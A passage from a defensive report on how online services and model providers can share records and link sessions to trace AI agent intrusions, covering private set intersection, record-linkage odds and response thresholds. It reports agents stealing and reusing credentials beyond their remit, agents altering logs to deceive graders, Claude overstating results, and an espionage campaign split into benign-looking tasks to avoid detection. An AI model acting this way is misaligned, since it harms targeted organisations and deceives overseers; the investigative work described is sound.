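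Under the second design, members' separate decisions can also start to look like an agreement if they discuss whether they plan to block an agent, or if the body penalises members that don't block it. Each member should write down its own reasons for a block. The rule suggested earlier for protecting users, that nobody suspends an account on a shared indicator alone, also helps keep these decisions independent.

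### Does antitrust law prevent useful sharing?

AI companies have given some evidence that antitrust concerns limit their cooperation on safety. Anthropic has said that clearer rules would help determine whether and how laboratories can work together on safety standards, according to comments by the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group. The comments also link antitrust concerns to the fact that a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic covered only released models, though companies have other reasons to keep unreleased models from a rival.

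Private lawsuits are another reason for caution, because a successful plaintiff can recover three times the damage. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September suit alleging that the four companies harmed paying subscribers by coordinating to slow AI development. That case concerns the pace of product development, which is much closer to the core of antitrust law than sharing a list of file names.

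The same distinction applies to most of the political argument. AI companies have sought a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. They may be right about the slowdown, but that is not a reason to stop two cloud providers from comparing hashes.

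Good evidence suggests that companies can already share a lot. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. The International Center for Law & Economics adds that they were unsure how much they could lawfully share, so their cooperation was limited but not prevented. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also sees more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

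In July 2026, Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill to create a new antitrust exemption for AI companies that share information about risks from the most advanced models. The announcement from Banks's office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), acknowledges that existing law already allows sharing about cyber threats. According to PolicyRisk, companies using the exemption would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only for security, and they still could not fix prices or divide markets. The bill could help where a danger falls outside the 2015 Act, but a service can share an ordinary threat indicator without waiting for the bill to pass.

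Companies that hesitate on antitrust grounds to share technical traces from a real incident are mostly being overcautious. Their concern is better founded for raw logs, joint blocking and details of unreleased models. Hesitation still slows the response to an incident, but a sharing group can avoid most of the delay by having its lawyers approve a short list of fields in advance. A responder can then send a file name, for example, at any hour without asking anyone.

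## Comparing records without handing them over

A responder can openly send a file name to another service, but sharing a list of accounts is more awkward. Suppose the forum in the invented case has 40 accounts that might belong to the agent, and the code host has suspended 60. Some of these accounts probably belong to innocent people, so the two services want to find the names that appear on both lists without revealing the rest to each other. They face the same problem with network addresses and stolen passwords.

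### Why hashing is not enough

The obvious idea is for the forum and the code host to hash their addresses and compare the hashes. A hash function always gives the same short code for the same input, and nobody can run it backwards.

This fails because the recipient can hash every possible address and see which results are on the list, without running the function backwards. IPv4, the older and still very common form of internet address, allows about 4.3 billion addresses. A single graphics card can compute a billion hashes a second, so the recipient can try them all in about four seconds. Adding a random string to each address before hashing doesn't help, because both services must use the same string for their codes to match, so the recipient knows it.

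Account names are harder to list in full, but old data leaks, public member pages and lists of common passwords supply plenty of guesses. A service can safely send a plain hash of a long random access token, however, because the token has more possible values than any computer could try.

The two services can improve on this by mixing a shared secret key into every hash. Someone who steals the list then can't test guesses without the key, but the other service still can because it has the key.

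A trusted intermediary, such as an ISAC, removes that weakness if the services don't give it the key. Each service sends its keyed hashes to the ISAC, which compares them and reports the matches. The ISAC can't read the entries, and neither service sees the other's list. However, the ISAC learns how much the lists overlap, and if it passed one service's hashes to the other, the recipient could use the key to test every address against them. Members already trust an ISAC with a good deal, so many groups would reasonably accept that risk.

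### Private set intersection, step by step

Private set intersection (PSI) lets two parties find the entries they have in common without an intermediary. One of the simplest versions uses the same mathematics as Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a standard way for two computers to agree on a secret over an insecure connection. SecretFlow's *Private Set Intersection(PSI)*, the documentation for an open-source implementation, credits this version to a 1999 paper by Huberman, Franklin and Hogg.

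Each service disguises, or masks, its entries with a secret key that it never reveals. The method works because applying two masks in either order gives the same result.

In this toy example, a service masks a number by raising it to the power of its key, dividing by 47 and keeping the remainder. The forum's key is 3 and the code host's is 5. Both start by turning each account name into a number with the same public rule. The steps follow the outline in Ant Group's *PSI based on ECDH*:

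1. The forum masks its numbers and sends the results (17, 14 and 36) to the code host.
2. The code host masks its own numbers and sends the results (28, 21 and 9) to the forum in random order.
3. Each service applies its own key to the numbers it received.
4. The code host returns the forum's numbers, now under both keys, in their original order.
5. The forum looks for numbers that appear in both doubly masked lists.

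| Account | Starting number | After its owner's key | After both keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum: mossgate | 4 | 17 | 34 |
| Forum: quill77 | 7 | 14 | **3** |
| Forum: tarn-ops | 12 | 36 | 18 |
| Code host: quill77 | 7 | 28 | **3** |
| Code host: hobnail | 6 | 21 | 2 |
| Code host: fenwick | 8 | 9 | 24 |

For quill77, the forum computes 7³, which is 343 and leaves a remainder of 14 after division by 47. The code host raises 14 to the fifth power, which leaves 3 after the same division. The code host also computes 7⁵, which leaves 28, and the forum cubes 28, which again leaves 3. The results match because both are the remainder of 7¹⁵ after division by 47.

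The forum finds a 3 in second place on its returned list, which shows that quill77 is on both services. It also has the numbers 2 and 24 but can't turn them back into names. To check a guess such as "hobnail", it would need the code host's key. With numbers this small, anyone could try every key, so real systems use points on an elliptic curve, which allow about 10⁷⁷ keys.

So far only the forum knows the result. The code host can learn it too if the forum returns the code host's doubly masked numbers, but the forum already has the result and could refuse. The services should agree beforehand who will learn the result.

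The two services also have to prepare their entries identically, because "Quill77" and "quill77" produce unrelated numbers. IETF's *ECDH-PSI* (2024) is a draft specification for this kind of exchange, but that version expired in April 2025. The easiest solution is for both to run the same software.

### What it costs

With 40 accounts on one side and 60 on the other, the computation takes a fraction of a second. Researchers usually test much longer lists, and the figures below are for 1,048,576 entries per service. They come from different machines and networks, so they are only a rough guide.

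| Who takes part | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| Two services that follow the rules | 0.37 seconds | About 25 MB |
| Two services, with protection against one that breaks the rules | 6.2 seconds | Under 59 MB |
| 15 services, one of which may be compromised | 3.6 seconds | 527 MB |
| 10 services, up to eight of which may break the rules | 8.8 seconds | 1,140 MB |

The first row is from *Blazing Fast PSI from Improved OKVS and Subfield VOLE* (2022) and the second is from Rindal and Schoppmann's *VOLE-PSI*. Both papers use newer methods than Diffie–Hellman. The last two rows are from *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection from Intersection-Gated Oblivious Pseudorandom Function* (2026), and their times cover only the online phase.

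Ordinary multi-party PSI finds only entries that appear on every list. Investigators rarely want this, because an agent may have used only three of 15 services. In *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection*, Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum (2025) describe a method for finding addresses that appear in at least a chosen number of logs. They tested it on a week of network logs from 54 institutions in a Canadian research and education network.

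The method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. If the threshold is three, the institutions use a shared secret key to derive a parabola for each address, whose value at position zero is always zero. Each institution sends a central computer, the aggregator, one point on the parabola for every address in its log. One or two points reveal nothing. If three institutions logged the same address, their three points give a parabola that equals zero at position zero, which three unrelated points almost never do. The aggregator then sends those institutions a list of which of their entries matched, without learning the address.

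The researchers ran the comparison themselves, on one hour of traffic at a time. On a server with 80 processor cores, the aggregator's share of the work took 170 seconds on average, with logs from 33 institutions. In the worst hour it took 438 seconds, with 40 institutions and 220,011 addresses in the longest list. Arpaci and colleagues estimate that the previous best method would have needed days. Their fast version assumes that the aggregator doesn't collude with any institution, because an aggregator with the key could test every address. A slower version divides the key among several holders.

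The test data came from a setting where meeting the threshold is itself a sign of suspicious activity, because an outside address that connects to internal machines at three universities within an hour is behaving oddly. But an address that visits a wiki, a code host and a forum within an hour may just belong to a programmer at work, so online services should enter into the comparison only addresses from sessions they already suspect.

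### What a dishonest partner can learn

Even when every service follows the protocol, each normally learns the length of the others' lists as well as the matches. A service that entered every active account would show competitors how many it has, which is another reason to enter only suspected accounts. A service can also pad its list with random entries to hide its true length. Matches that identify people are still personal data, however they were found.

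Cryptographers distinguish "semi-honest" parties, who follow the steps but study every message for extra information, from "malicious" ones, who may break the rules. Even protection against malicious parties doesn't stop a service from lying about what is in its logs. A code host could add a journalist's email address to its list to find out whether the journalist has an account on the forum. Arpaci and colleagues acknowledge that private set intersection (PSI) remains open to this "input substitution" even with such protection.

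In the extreme case, the code host could enter all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses. At the data rate in the first row of the table, this would require exchanging about 100 GB, which a large company could easily do. But the forum would notice the length of the list, so a limit on entries prevents the crudest probing. The services should also limit how often they run comparisons and keep a record of each one.

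To discourage smaller lies, each service can send a hash of its whole list, with a long random number mixed in, before the comparison starts. The service can't alter the list afterwards without changing the hash, so an independent auditor can later check the entries against the original logs. No cryptographic method will reveal that a service left out an entry to hide its own involvement.

A more cautious option than ordinary private set intersection (PSI) reveals only the number of matches. *Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation* (2014) describes both. Services can count matches first and stop if there are none. But a dishonest service can run the count twice, adding one name to its own list the second time. If the count rises, that name is on the other service's list.

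### Fingerprints match only roughly

These methods suit account names, credentials and file hashes, which are either identical or different. Exact matching fails if even one digit changes, and fingerprints vary from one visit to the next, as the order of Browser Use's headers did in the tests by Kang and colleagues. An agent's pauses between actions also change on every run.

"Fuzzy" PSI allows for this by treating each fingerprint as a list of measurements, such as average pause and typing speed, and reporting pairs that differ by less than a set threshold. It is much less mature than exact matching. According to *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (2026), exact matching is already used in products that find a user's contacts or check for leaked passwords, while fuzzy matching can face severe bottlenecks when the threshold is large. *Fuzzy PSI from Symmetric Primitives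 with Exact Logarithmic Dependence on Distance Threshold* (2026) describes the field as still in a comparatively early research phase.

Private comparison is quickly getting faster. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026) reports a protocol up to 145 times faster than an earlier one, though some of the protocols in its comparison ran out of memory. Its tests used at most 65,536 entries with 4 to 16 measurements each. Kang and colleagues' classifier used 188 features, so an investigator would have to leave most of them out to stay within the tested range.

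Even if fuzzy matching were more efficient, it would have limited value here because it would mostly find customers of the same agent product. A loose matching threshold also helps a dishonest partner, since each made-up entry tests a range of fingerprints at once. Services can usually avoid fuzzy matching by first running an exact comparison of account names or addresses, then openly exchanging the technical fingerprints of the few sessions that match.

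Text is a partial exception, because services can break each post into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and compare the runs exactly. This would have caught the log entry that an agent reused almost word for word in Pasquini and colleagues' study. Services can similarly round numbers before comparing them, but this misses some close pairs. For example, if they round pauses to the nearest second, 2.4 seconds becomes 2 and 2.6 becomes 3.

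### Exchanges that already work in other fields

Companies already compare records of terrorist content, child sexual abuse and fraud. Their schemes rely more on vetting members and restricting how members use the data than on advanced cryptography.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a nonprofit that technology companies set up in 2017, runs a database of hashes of terrorist images, videos and documents. A member that finds such a video adds its hash and a label, and other members check their own uploads against it. GIFCT (2025) reported that the database held about 2.3 million hashes, representing roughly 408,000 distinct items, at the end of 2024. Some are cryptographic hashes, which match only identical files, and others are perceptual hashes, which also match similar-looking files, such as a resized picture. Plain hashing is much safer for videos than for addresses,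 because nobody can list every possible video.

The database contains no user data, and adding a hash doesn't automatically remove any content, because each member decides what to do under its own rules. Members can say whether they agree with a label, but they had done so for only about 2% of hashes, so a mistake could easily go unnoticed. GIFCT's account of the database gives no figure for how many matches members found, which makes the database's effect hard to judge.

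Lantern is a closer model for agents because its members also share information about accounts. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched it in 2023 to combat child sexual exploitation. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 983,602 signals from 2025. Most were web addresses and hashes, and only 6,941 were pieces of account information. Members reported action against 31,504 accounts, not counting action by the companies that sent the signals.

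That is a steep fall from the 102,082 accounts in Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*, even though membership grew. Reporting is voluntary, and the Tech Coalition cautions that year-to-year changes partly reflect how companies process signals and count results. It also wants members to share more account information and more recent events, because companies have often already dealt with older activity. A pilot with payment companies provides better evidence of usefulness. Tech Coalition's *Integrating financial institutions into Lantern* reports that 1,935 signals helped trigger 108 investigations, or about one for every 18 signals.

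Lantern doesn't allow automated enforcement, so a company must find a violation of its own rules before it acts. This protects users, but the review takes staff. BSR, a consultancy that assessed the programme's human-rights risks, found that companies need dedicated resources to use it well. A volunteer wiki would struggle to provide them.

The Global Signal Exchange collects reports of scams and fraud from many sources. It began with web and network addresses and lets vetted partners choose who receives their data, according to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Update on the Global Signal Exchange* (2025). In its best-known case, Britain's National Crime Agency shared 87 email addresses and four web addresses. New Business' *How 87 email addresses became 50,000 disruptions* (2026) reports that these led to the discovery of nearly 50,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 5,000 fake websites.

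The exchange chose to publicise this case, so its yield isn't typical, and there is no published count of accounts Google might have closed by mistake or found anyway. Google's investigators found most of the additional accounts themselves because they could see what connected the Gmail accounts. An agent investigation could work the same way. A forum that sends five good traces to a cloud provider may learn more than it would by comparing thousands of entries with another forum.

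### What carries over to agents

A group that tracks agents could copy the rule that members check their own records before acting, along with the labels, the feedback and the right to withdraw an entry. It could also copy Lantern's practice of sending its most sensitive signals, which concern children who appear to have abused others, only to the company involved. It should handle the names of hijacked accounts in a similar way.

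A terrorist video stays recognisable for years, and members of a shared list prohibit it wherever it appears, whereas an agent may use a script for only one afternoon. An account name or address isn't harmful in itself, so members would need some record of what the account did. They would also disagree more about what belongs on the list. Nearly every company bans child abuse material, but Amazon and Perplexity disagree about whether a shopping agent may visit a store.

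Speed is the biggest difference. In 2025, 22 Lantern participants used its user interface and only five connected their software to it directly. Working through the interface is too slow if an agent finishes within hours. GIFCT's procedure for live attacks is a better model. Staff alert members while violent footage is still spreading, and members and staff activated the procedure 14 times in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). Anthropic and GitHub joined GIFCT that year, so a model provider and a large code host already have some experience with this approach. To use it for agents, they would need a separate agreement that settles the software, the entry format and the maximum list length before an incident.

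## Deciding whether two services saw the same agent

When two services compare records and find the same address, fingerprint or credential in both, they have to decide whether they saw the same agent or the match is a coincidence. Statisticians have long worked on a very similar problem, record linkage, which means finding entries about the same person in two separate files. Their method also works for agents, and it shows why a match that looks convincing can easily be wrong.

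### The Fellegi–Sunter method

Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), set out the standard method while working at Canada's national statistics office. An analyst compares a record from one file with a record from the other, item by item. Each item has two probabilities:

- *m* is the probability that the item agrees if the two records have the same source.
- *u* is the probability that the item agrees if they have different sources.

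Dividing *m* by *u* gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the agreement is if the records have the same source than if they have different sources. A rare surname has a higher ratio than a common one because unrelated people seldom share it. If the records disagree on an item, the analyst uses (1 − *m*) ÷ (1 − *u*) instead, which is normally below 1 and counts against a link. An item missing from either record has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't affect the result.

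The analyst multiplies the ratios and compares the result with two thresholds. The pair is a link if the result is above the upper threshold, a non-link if it is below the lower one, and a "possible link" that a person has to investigate if it falls between them. The thresholds depend on how often the analyst can tolerate linking an unrelated pair and how often they can tolerate rejecting a true one. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any two such error rates, no other rule leaves fewer pairs undecided. They also warned that manual review is expensive, so a method that leaves many pairs undecided is of doubtful use.

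Error rates alone can mislead when there are many records to search. A rule that wrongly links only 1% of unrelated pairs sounds accurate, but a service that checks 50,000 sessions against one suspect will get about 500 false links. The analyst therefore also needs to know how likely a link was before looking at the evidence:

**posterior odds = prior odds × (*m*₁ ÷ *u*₁) × (*m*₂ ÷ *u*₂) × …**

The prior odds are the odds of a link before any comparison, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Each bracket is the likelihood ratio for one item. Odds of 1 to 50 mean a probability of about 2% that the link is right.

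### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The forum has one suspicious session. The code host had 50,000 agent sessions that afternoon, and one of them may belong to the same agent. An analyst picks a code host session that matches the forum session on three items.

| Item that agrees | Share of unrelated sessions that have it | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability | Unrelated sessions still matching |
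|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 1 to 50,000 | 0.002% | 50,000 |
| Product fingerprint | 20% | 5 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| Address range | 0.5% | 200 | 1 to 50 | 2% | 50 |
| Credential | 0.1% | 1,000 | 20 to 1 | 95% | 0.05 |

A session at the code host that matches on product and on the same half-percent of addresses has only a 2% chance of being the right one, because about 50 unrelated sessions there would match just as well. An investigator who saw those two matches would probably still feel quite sure of the link. Matching the credential too makes the link much more certain, because only one unrelated session in 1,000 would hold it.

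The table assumes that the same agent would always match on every item (*m* = 1), but real agents change machines. If the same agent would appear in the same address range only 60% of the time, the ratio for that item falls from 200 to 120. A different address range would then be weak evidence against a link, reducing the odds only to about 40% of their previous value.

It also assumes that the agent used the code host at all. If the chance of that was only one in ten, the final odds of 20 to 1 fall to 2 to 1, or 67%. Investigators can improve the odds by searching a smaller pool, which Fellegi and Sunter call blocking. If the agent must have used the code host within a particular half-hour, and the host had 1,000 sessions in that time, the fingerprint and address range alone bring the odds to even. The search will miss the agent if it saved its file the day before. Investigators who use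 the time to narrow the pool also can't count it again as evidence.

The code host can estimate *u* by counting how many of its own sessions have each feature. Published averages are a poor substitute, because a product that accounts for 20% of sessions on a code host may be rare on a wiki. Very active accounts also match others more often by chance. To allow for this, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, compare each similarity with the level expected by chance, given the accounts' activity and the popularity of the shared items. They tested the method on nine labelled sets of accounts from information operations, covering more than 152,000 accounts. Combining several indicators improved detection, though results varied between operations.

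### When two pieces of evidence are really one

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the items are independent, both among true matches and among unrelated pairs. The fingerprint and the address range often aren't independent. Some companies run their agents from their own data centres, so every session from such a company's address range will have the same product fingerprint.

In the example, 0.5% of the code host's sessions, or 250, come from the address range. If they all use the same product, the fingerprint doesn't exclude any of them. The address range and fingerprint together then have a likelihood ratio of 200 instead of 1,000, and the odds before the credential are 1 to 250. The credential raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, which leaves a one in five chance of blaming the wrong customer.

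Fellegi and Sunter's remedy is to group related items and treat them as one. The code host can use the share of sessions that have both the fingerprint and the address range as *u*. This takes a single search, and an analyst should do it for any two items that might have a common cause.

### Leaked credentials and shared accounts

A credential is strong evidence only if few others could have it. Once someone posts it publicly, any agent that looks for exposed logins may find it. If one in 50 unrelated sessions would have the credential, its likelihood ratio is 50 instead of 1,000, and the odds in the original example become even.

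Before relying on a credential to link activity, an investigator should search public leaks for it and ask its issuer how many people or programs were supposed to have it. OpenAI reports that it gave many of its research agents the same login for its package store. An investigator who found that login in two places would have learned which environment the agents came from, but not whether the same agent had been in both.

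A staging account, where agents keep files, has the same limitation. Two sessions that use it probably belong to one campaign, but they may be different agents with different tasks. Agents can also reuse what others left behind. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model recovered key material that earlier agents had left in the company's package store, and used it to regain administrator access. Matching the key would have linked the two groups' activity, but that activity came from different sessions and different models.

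### What the overlaps of 20 July were worth

OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their two investigations through a pair of stolen credentials, an account at Organization 1, and the hostname of OpenAI's package server. The ratios below are rough guesses for illustration, because neither company has published any.

| Overlap | How it could arise in unrelated incidents | Rough ratio | What it points to |
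|---|---|---|---|
| Two stolen credentials | Two intruders found them in the same public leak | 10 if they had leaked, 1,000 or more if not | A campaign |
| Organization 1 account | Two intruders used the same leaked login | 200 | A campaign |
| OpenAI's hostname | Ordinary traffic from a customer got mixed in with the intruder's | 100 | OpenAI's systems |

The prior odds were much better than in the forum's case. Hugging Face had announced an intrusion by AI agents four days earlier, and OpenAI had just found Hugging Face credentials among files its own agents had stored. Few other companies could have been in that position. OpenAI was also checking one known incident rather than searching thousands for a match. Odds of 1 to 10 seem a cautious starting point.

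The credentials are the hardest to assess. OpenAI's report doesn't establish whether those two had leaked publicly or came from inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had replaced them, but this alone would prove little because it had also begun replacing secrets as a precaution. But OpenAI adds that Hugging Face had detected an attacker taking those same credentials, which makes the overlap more significant.

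The Organization 1 account is better evidence, even though its login was public. According to Willison, the agents found it in an archive of leaked Pastebin posts. There are so many leaked logins that two unrelated intruders would be very unlikely to pick the same one to store their files in the same week. The hostname is valuable because it turned up in Hugging Face's investigation of the intruder. It would have meant little in Hugging Face's ordinary logs, since OpenAI was a customer.

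The overlaps were probably not independent. OpenAI found the credentials inside the Organization 1 account, and once both companies had identified that account as the intruder's store, they would expect to find stolen credentials in it. The agents also kept files there for attacks on OpenAI's package server, so Hugging Face may have found the hostname in the same place. On the most cautious view, only the account counts as evidence, and the odds are 20 to 1. If the overlaps were independent and the credentials had leaked, the combined ratio would be 200,000 and the odds 20,000 to 1. The true odds are probably between those two figures.

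Even the lower figure was ample reason for the companies to combine their investigations. Together, the overlaps left little doubt that both companies were investigating the same campaign, and gave good reason to think it had passed through OpenAI's systems. The companies could not use them to identify any one of the roughly 1,200 agents that METR and Redwood Research counted, or to show that OpenAI was the operator rather than another victim.

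### How sure to be before acting

A false link can make an innocent customer lose accounts on several services at once, while a missed link lets the agent continue. Which mistake is worse depends on what the service plans to do, so the threshold for linking should vary with the response.

Let *p* be the probability that the link is right, *B* the harm an action prevents if the link is right, and *C* the harm it does if the link is wrong. Acting is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when the odds that the link is right, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), are greater than *C* ÷ *B*.

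The table uses invented units of harm. Each row shows only the extra harm compared with the milder response above it, because a service that has already limited an account gains less by suspending it.

| Response | Extra harm prevented if right (*B*) | Extra harm done if wrong (*C*) | Odds needed | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch: keep fuller logs and have someone review them | 50 | 1 | 1 to 50 | 2% |
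| Limit: slow the account down and hold new posts for approval | 40 | 20 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Suspend on one service | 50 | 500 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Suspend on four more services | 40 | 2,000 | 50 to 1 | 98% |

In the forum's example, the fingerprint and address range justify only watching, and the code host would have to watch about 51 sessions to include the right one. The credential raises the odds to 20 to 1, which is enough for the code host to suspend the account but not for four other services to do the same. If the fingerprint and address range turn out to overlap, the odds are only 4 to 1. In that case, or if the credential had leaked, the code host should limit the account while it investigates.

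These thresholds fit Fellegi and Sunter's three decisions. A service can treat anything below 2% as no link and anything above 91% as a link, and investigate everything in between.

The thresholds should depend on how much harm a suspension would prevent and how much a mistake would do. If an agent is stealing credentials and a suspension would prevent ten times as much harm, even odds are enough. They are also enough if a suspended customer can reach a person and get the account back within an hour, because a mistake then does much less damage. A company needs still less evidence to act on its own systems. OpenAI began stopping its test runs on 19 July, the day before it connected them to Hugging Face, and a mistake would only have delayed some tests. A service should write down its thresholds before an incident, since people under pressure tend to find whatever evidence they have convincing.

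### Planted evidence and imitation

So far, *u* has covered only coincidence, but it also has to include deliberate copying. An unrelated agent or person may copy the evidence to shift the blame, to join in or as a joke, and this possibility limits how high the ratio can go. Suppose there is a 2% chance that whoever was behind an unrelated session deliberately copied the credential in the forum's example. *u* rises from 0.1% to 2.1%, the ratio falls from 1,000 to about 48, and the final odds drop from 20:1 to slightly worse than even. Finding more traces of the same kind won't help much, because someone who copies one can copy the rest.

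Evidence is harder to plant if the agent doesn't control it. An agent chooses its name and the wording of its posts, but the service's server records when a request arrived. OpenAI found that some of its agents had tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to deceive automatic graders. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately received. Matches that both services recorded before the incident became public are also harder to fake.

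Even evidence designed to identify an agent can be misused. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) tested AgentAnchor, which builds a hidden pattern into an agent's behaviour to show later who owns it. It identified owners correctly after several kinds of change to the logs, although severe damage removed the evidence. But when sessions reused an identifier, forged activity could be attributed to the genuine owner. A service that finds such a pattern should therefore check that the session identifier has not been used before blaming the owner.

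### Three checks on a link

The most persuasive check is to predict what a third service's logs will contain and then ask that service to look. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents found the Organization 1 login at 18:14 UTC on 9 July and first used it to upload a file at 18:59. If that is right, Organization 1 should have a record of an upload to the account at 18:59. An account that received ten uploads a day at random times would have one in any given minute less than 1% of the time, so finding one at 18:59 would be strong confirmation. The prediction must be specific, and investigators must write it down before they see the third service's records. If the logs are complete and the upload isn't there, something in the timeline is wrong.

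Investigators can also run the same comparison on sessions known to be unrelated, such as those from a month before the agent first appeared. Any links it produces are false. Even if the method makes no mistakes in *n* trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. After 300 trials without a mistake, the rate could be 1%, or 500 false links among 50,000 sessions. Showing that it is below one in 50,000 would take about 150,000 trials, which is feasible only for a computer.

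A comparison group can help evaluate a linking method even when nobody knows which links are correct. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) identified 734,173 Chinese-language accounts on the social network X as coordinated. X had suspended 96.79% of them, compared with 22.0% of a random sample of 57,200 other Chinese-language accounts. The difference supports the method, but the paper rightly does not present it as a measure of accuracy, because X doesn't publish its reasons for individual suspensions.

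Finally, a second analyst should examine the records without knowing what the first one concluded. It helps to mix the suspected pair with several pairs that only look similar, so that the analyst could plausibly choose the wrong one. An outside firm is a good choice for this review. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike validate its key findings about the July incident, though CrowdStrike was also working for OpenAI, the company under investigation.

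### How accurate linking has been in studies

No published study appears to give error rates for linking one autonomous AI agent's sessions across services. The closest work concerns accounts run by people.

In *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on when and how state-linked accounts posted on Twitter, then used them to find Reddit accounts belonging to Russia's Internet Research Agency. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary Reddit accounts, the models caught 43% to 74% of the agency's accounts. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1%, they caught 9% to 47%. The best result, 47% caught with 1% wrongly flagged, has a likelihood ratio of 47, which would raise the forum's starting odds only to about 1 to 1,000.

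The cutoff chosen on Reddit didn't carry over to Twitter, where it flagged 99% of ordinary accounts. The models were also better at recognising organised activity than at identifying who organised it. A model trained on an Iranian operation ranked the Russian accounts above ordinary ones almost as well as the model trained on Russian accounts did, apparently because the two operations kept similar office hours. Tian and Rizoiu also examined six pairs of accounts with the same name on both platforms and found them no more alike than random pairs. Agents may be even harder to link, because the method's success came mostly from the time of day accounts were active, and software can run around the clock.

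Text can give much better results. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models to match people's Hacker News forum accounts with their LinkedIn profiles, after removing direct identifiers. They found 45.1% of the true matches while keeping 99% of their claimed matches correct. An older method found 0.1% of the true matches.

Most of these tests assume that every account has a match somewhere, which an investigator can't. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision, the share of claimed matches that are correct:

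**precision = π × TPR ÷ (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)**

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match. Of those accounts, TPR is the share that the method matches correctly, and FMR is the share that it matches to the wrong account. FPIR is the share of accounts *without* a match for which the method claims one. When π is small, the result depends almost entirely on FPIR.

In a separate test on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues conclude that their method would still find about 9% of true matches at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. This is doubtful because they tested only 5,000 accounts without a match. Among ten million accounts, 1,000 would have a match and the method would find 90 of them, so 90% precision would allow only ten false links, or about one per million accounts. Even if the method made no mistakes on the 5,000 accounts, its true error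 rate could be as high as one in about 1,700, which would produce roughly 6,000 false links among the ten million.

Evidence from platforms for AI agents is thinner. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) looked for groups of coordinated accounts on one such platform, using signs such as more than ten agents posting in the same thread within five seconds. People checked 200 of the flagged accounts by hand and judged that 94% had been flagged correctly. The study did not measure how many coordinated accounts it missed or try to follow any accounts to another service.

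The data for a better test may already exist. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) reports that 17,745 of the 20,894 agents that had posted on Moltbook were publicly linked to their owners' Twitter accounts. Researchers could test whether a method can connect an agent with its operator by hiding those links and measuring how often the method recovers them, as Lermen and colleagues did with LinkedIn. Testing whether a method can recognise one agent on two services would require someone to run agents on both and record which was which.

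## Asking the model provider to trace and stop the agent

After two services compare their records, they may still be only fairly sure that they saw the same agent. The model provider can often settle whether they did, because it logs every call the agent makes to its model under an account. If the activity on both services traces back to one session in that log, nobody has to infer the link from likelihood ratios. The provider can also stop the agent on every service at once by cutting off the model it uses to decide what to do next, whereas a code host that suspends the agent's account stops it only on that host.

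### An espionage campaign seen by the provider

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) shows that a model provider can detect attacks on many separate organisations as part of one campaign. In mid-September 2025, the company detected operators using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

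Each target could see only the attempts on its own systems, which mostly involved common open-source security tools. Anthropic could see that the same operators were working on all the targets and how they divided the work. It estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, peaking at several operations a second, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Unlike an outside observer, a provider can read the instructions a person gave the agent.

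However, Anthropic also had trouble linking the activity, because the operators divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate and presented them as defensive security testing. The company noticed only because the activity went on for so long, and then needed ten days to map the campaign. During that time it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

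The log was also an imperfect record of what had happened to the targets. Claude often overstated its results, for example by reporting stolen credentials that didn't work, so somebody had to check its claims against the targets' own systems. Anthropic also couldn't see what the operators did without Claude, and it found signs that they had passed their access to other teams.

A provider's investigation can also start with a tip from outside. Anthropic's page on its Threat Intelligence team lists partners and public sources among the ways it finds misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a tip from a group that tracks Russian influence that led the company to an account producing propaganda in the Central African Republic. Banning accounts is now routine. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026,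 and those were only some of its bans.

### The canary protocol

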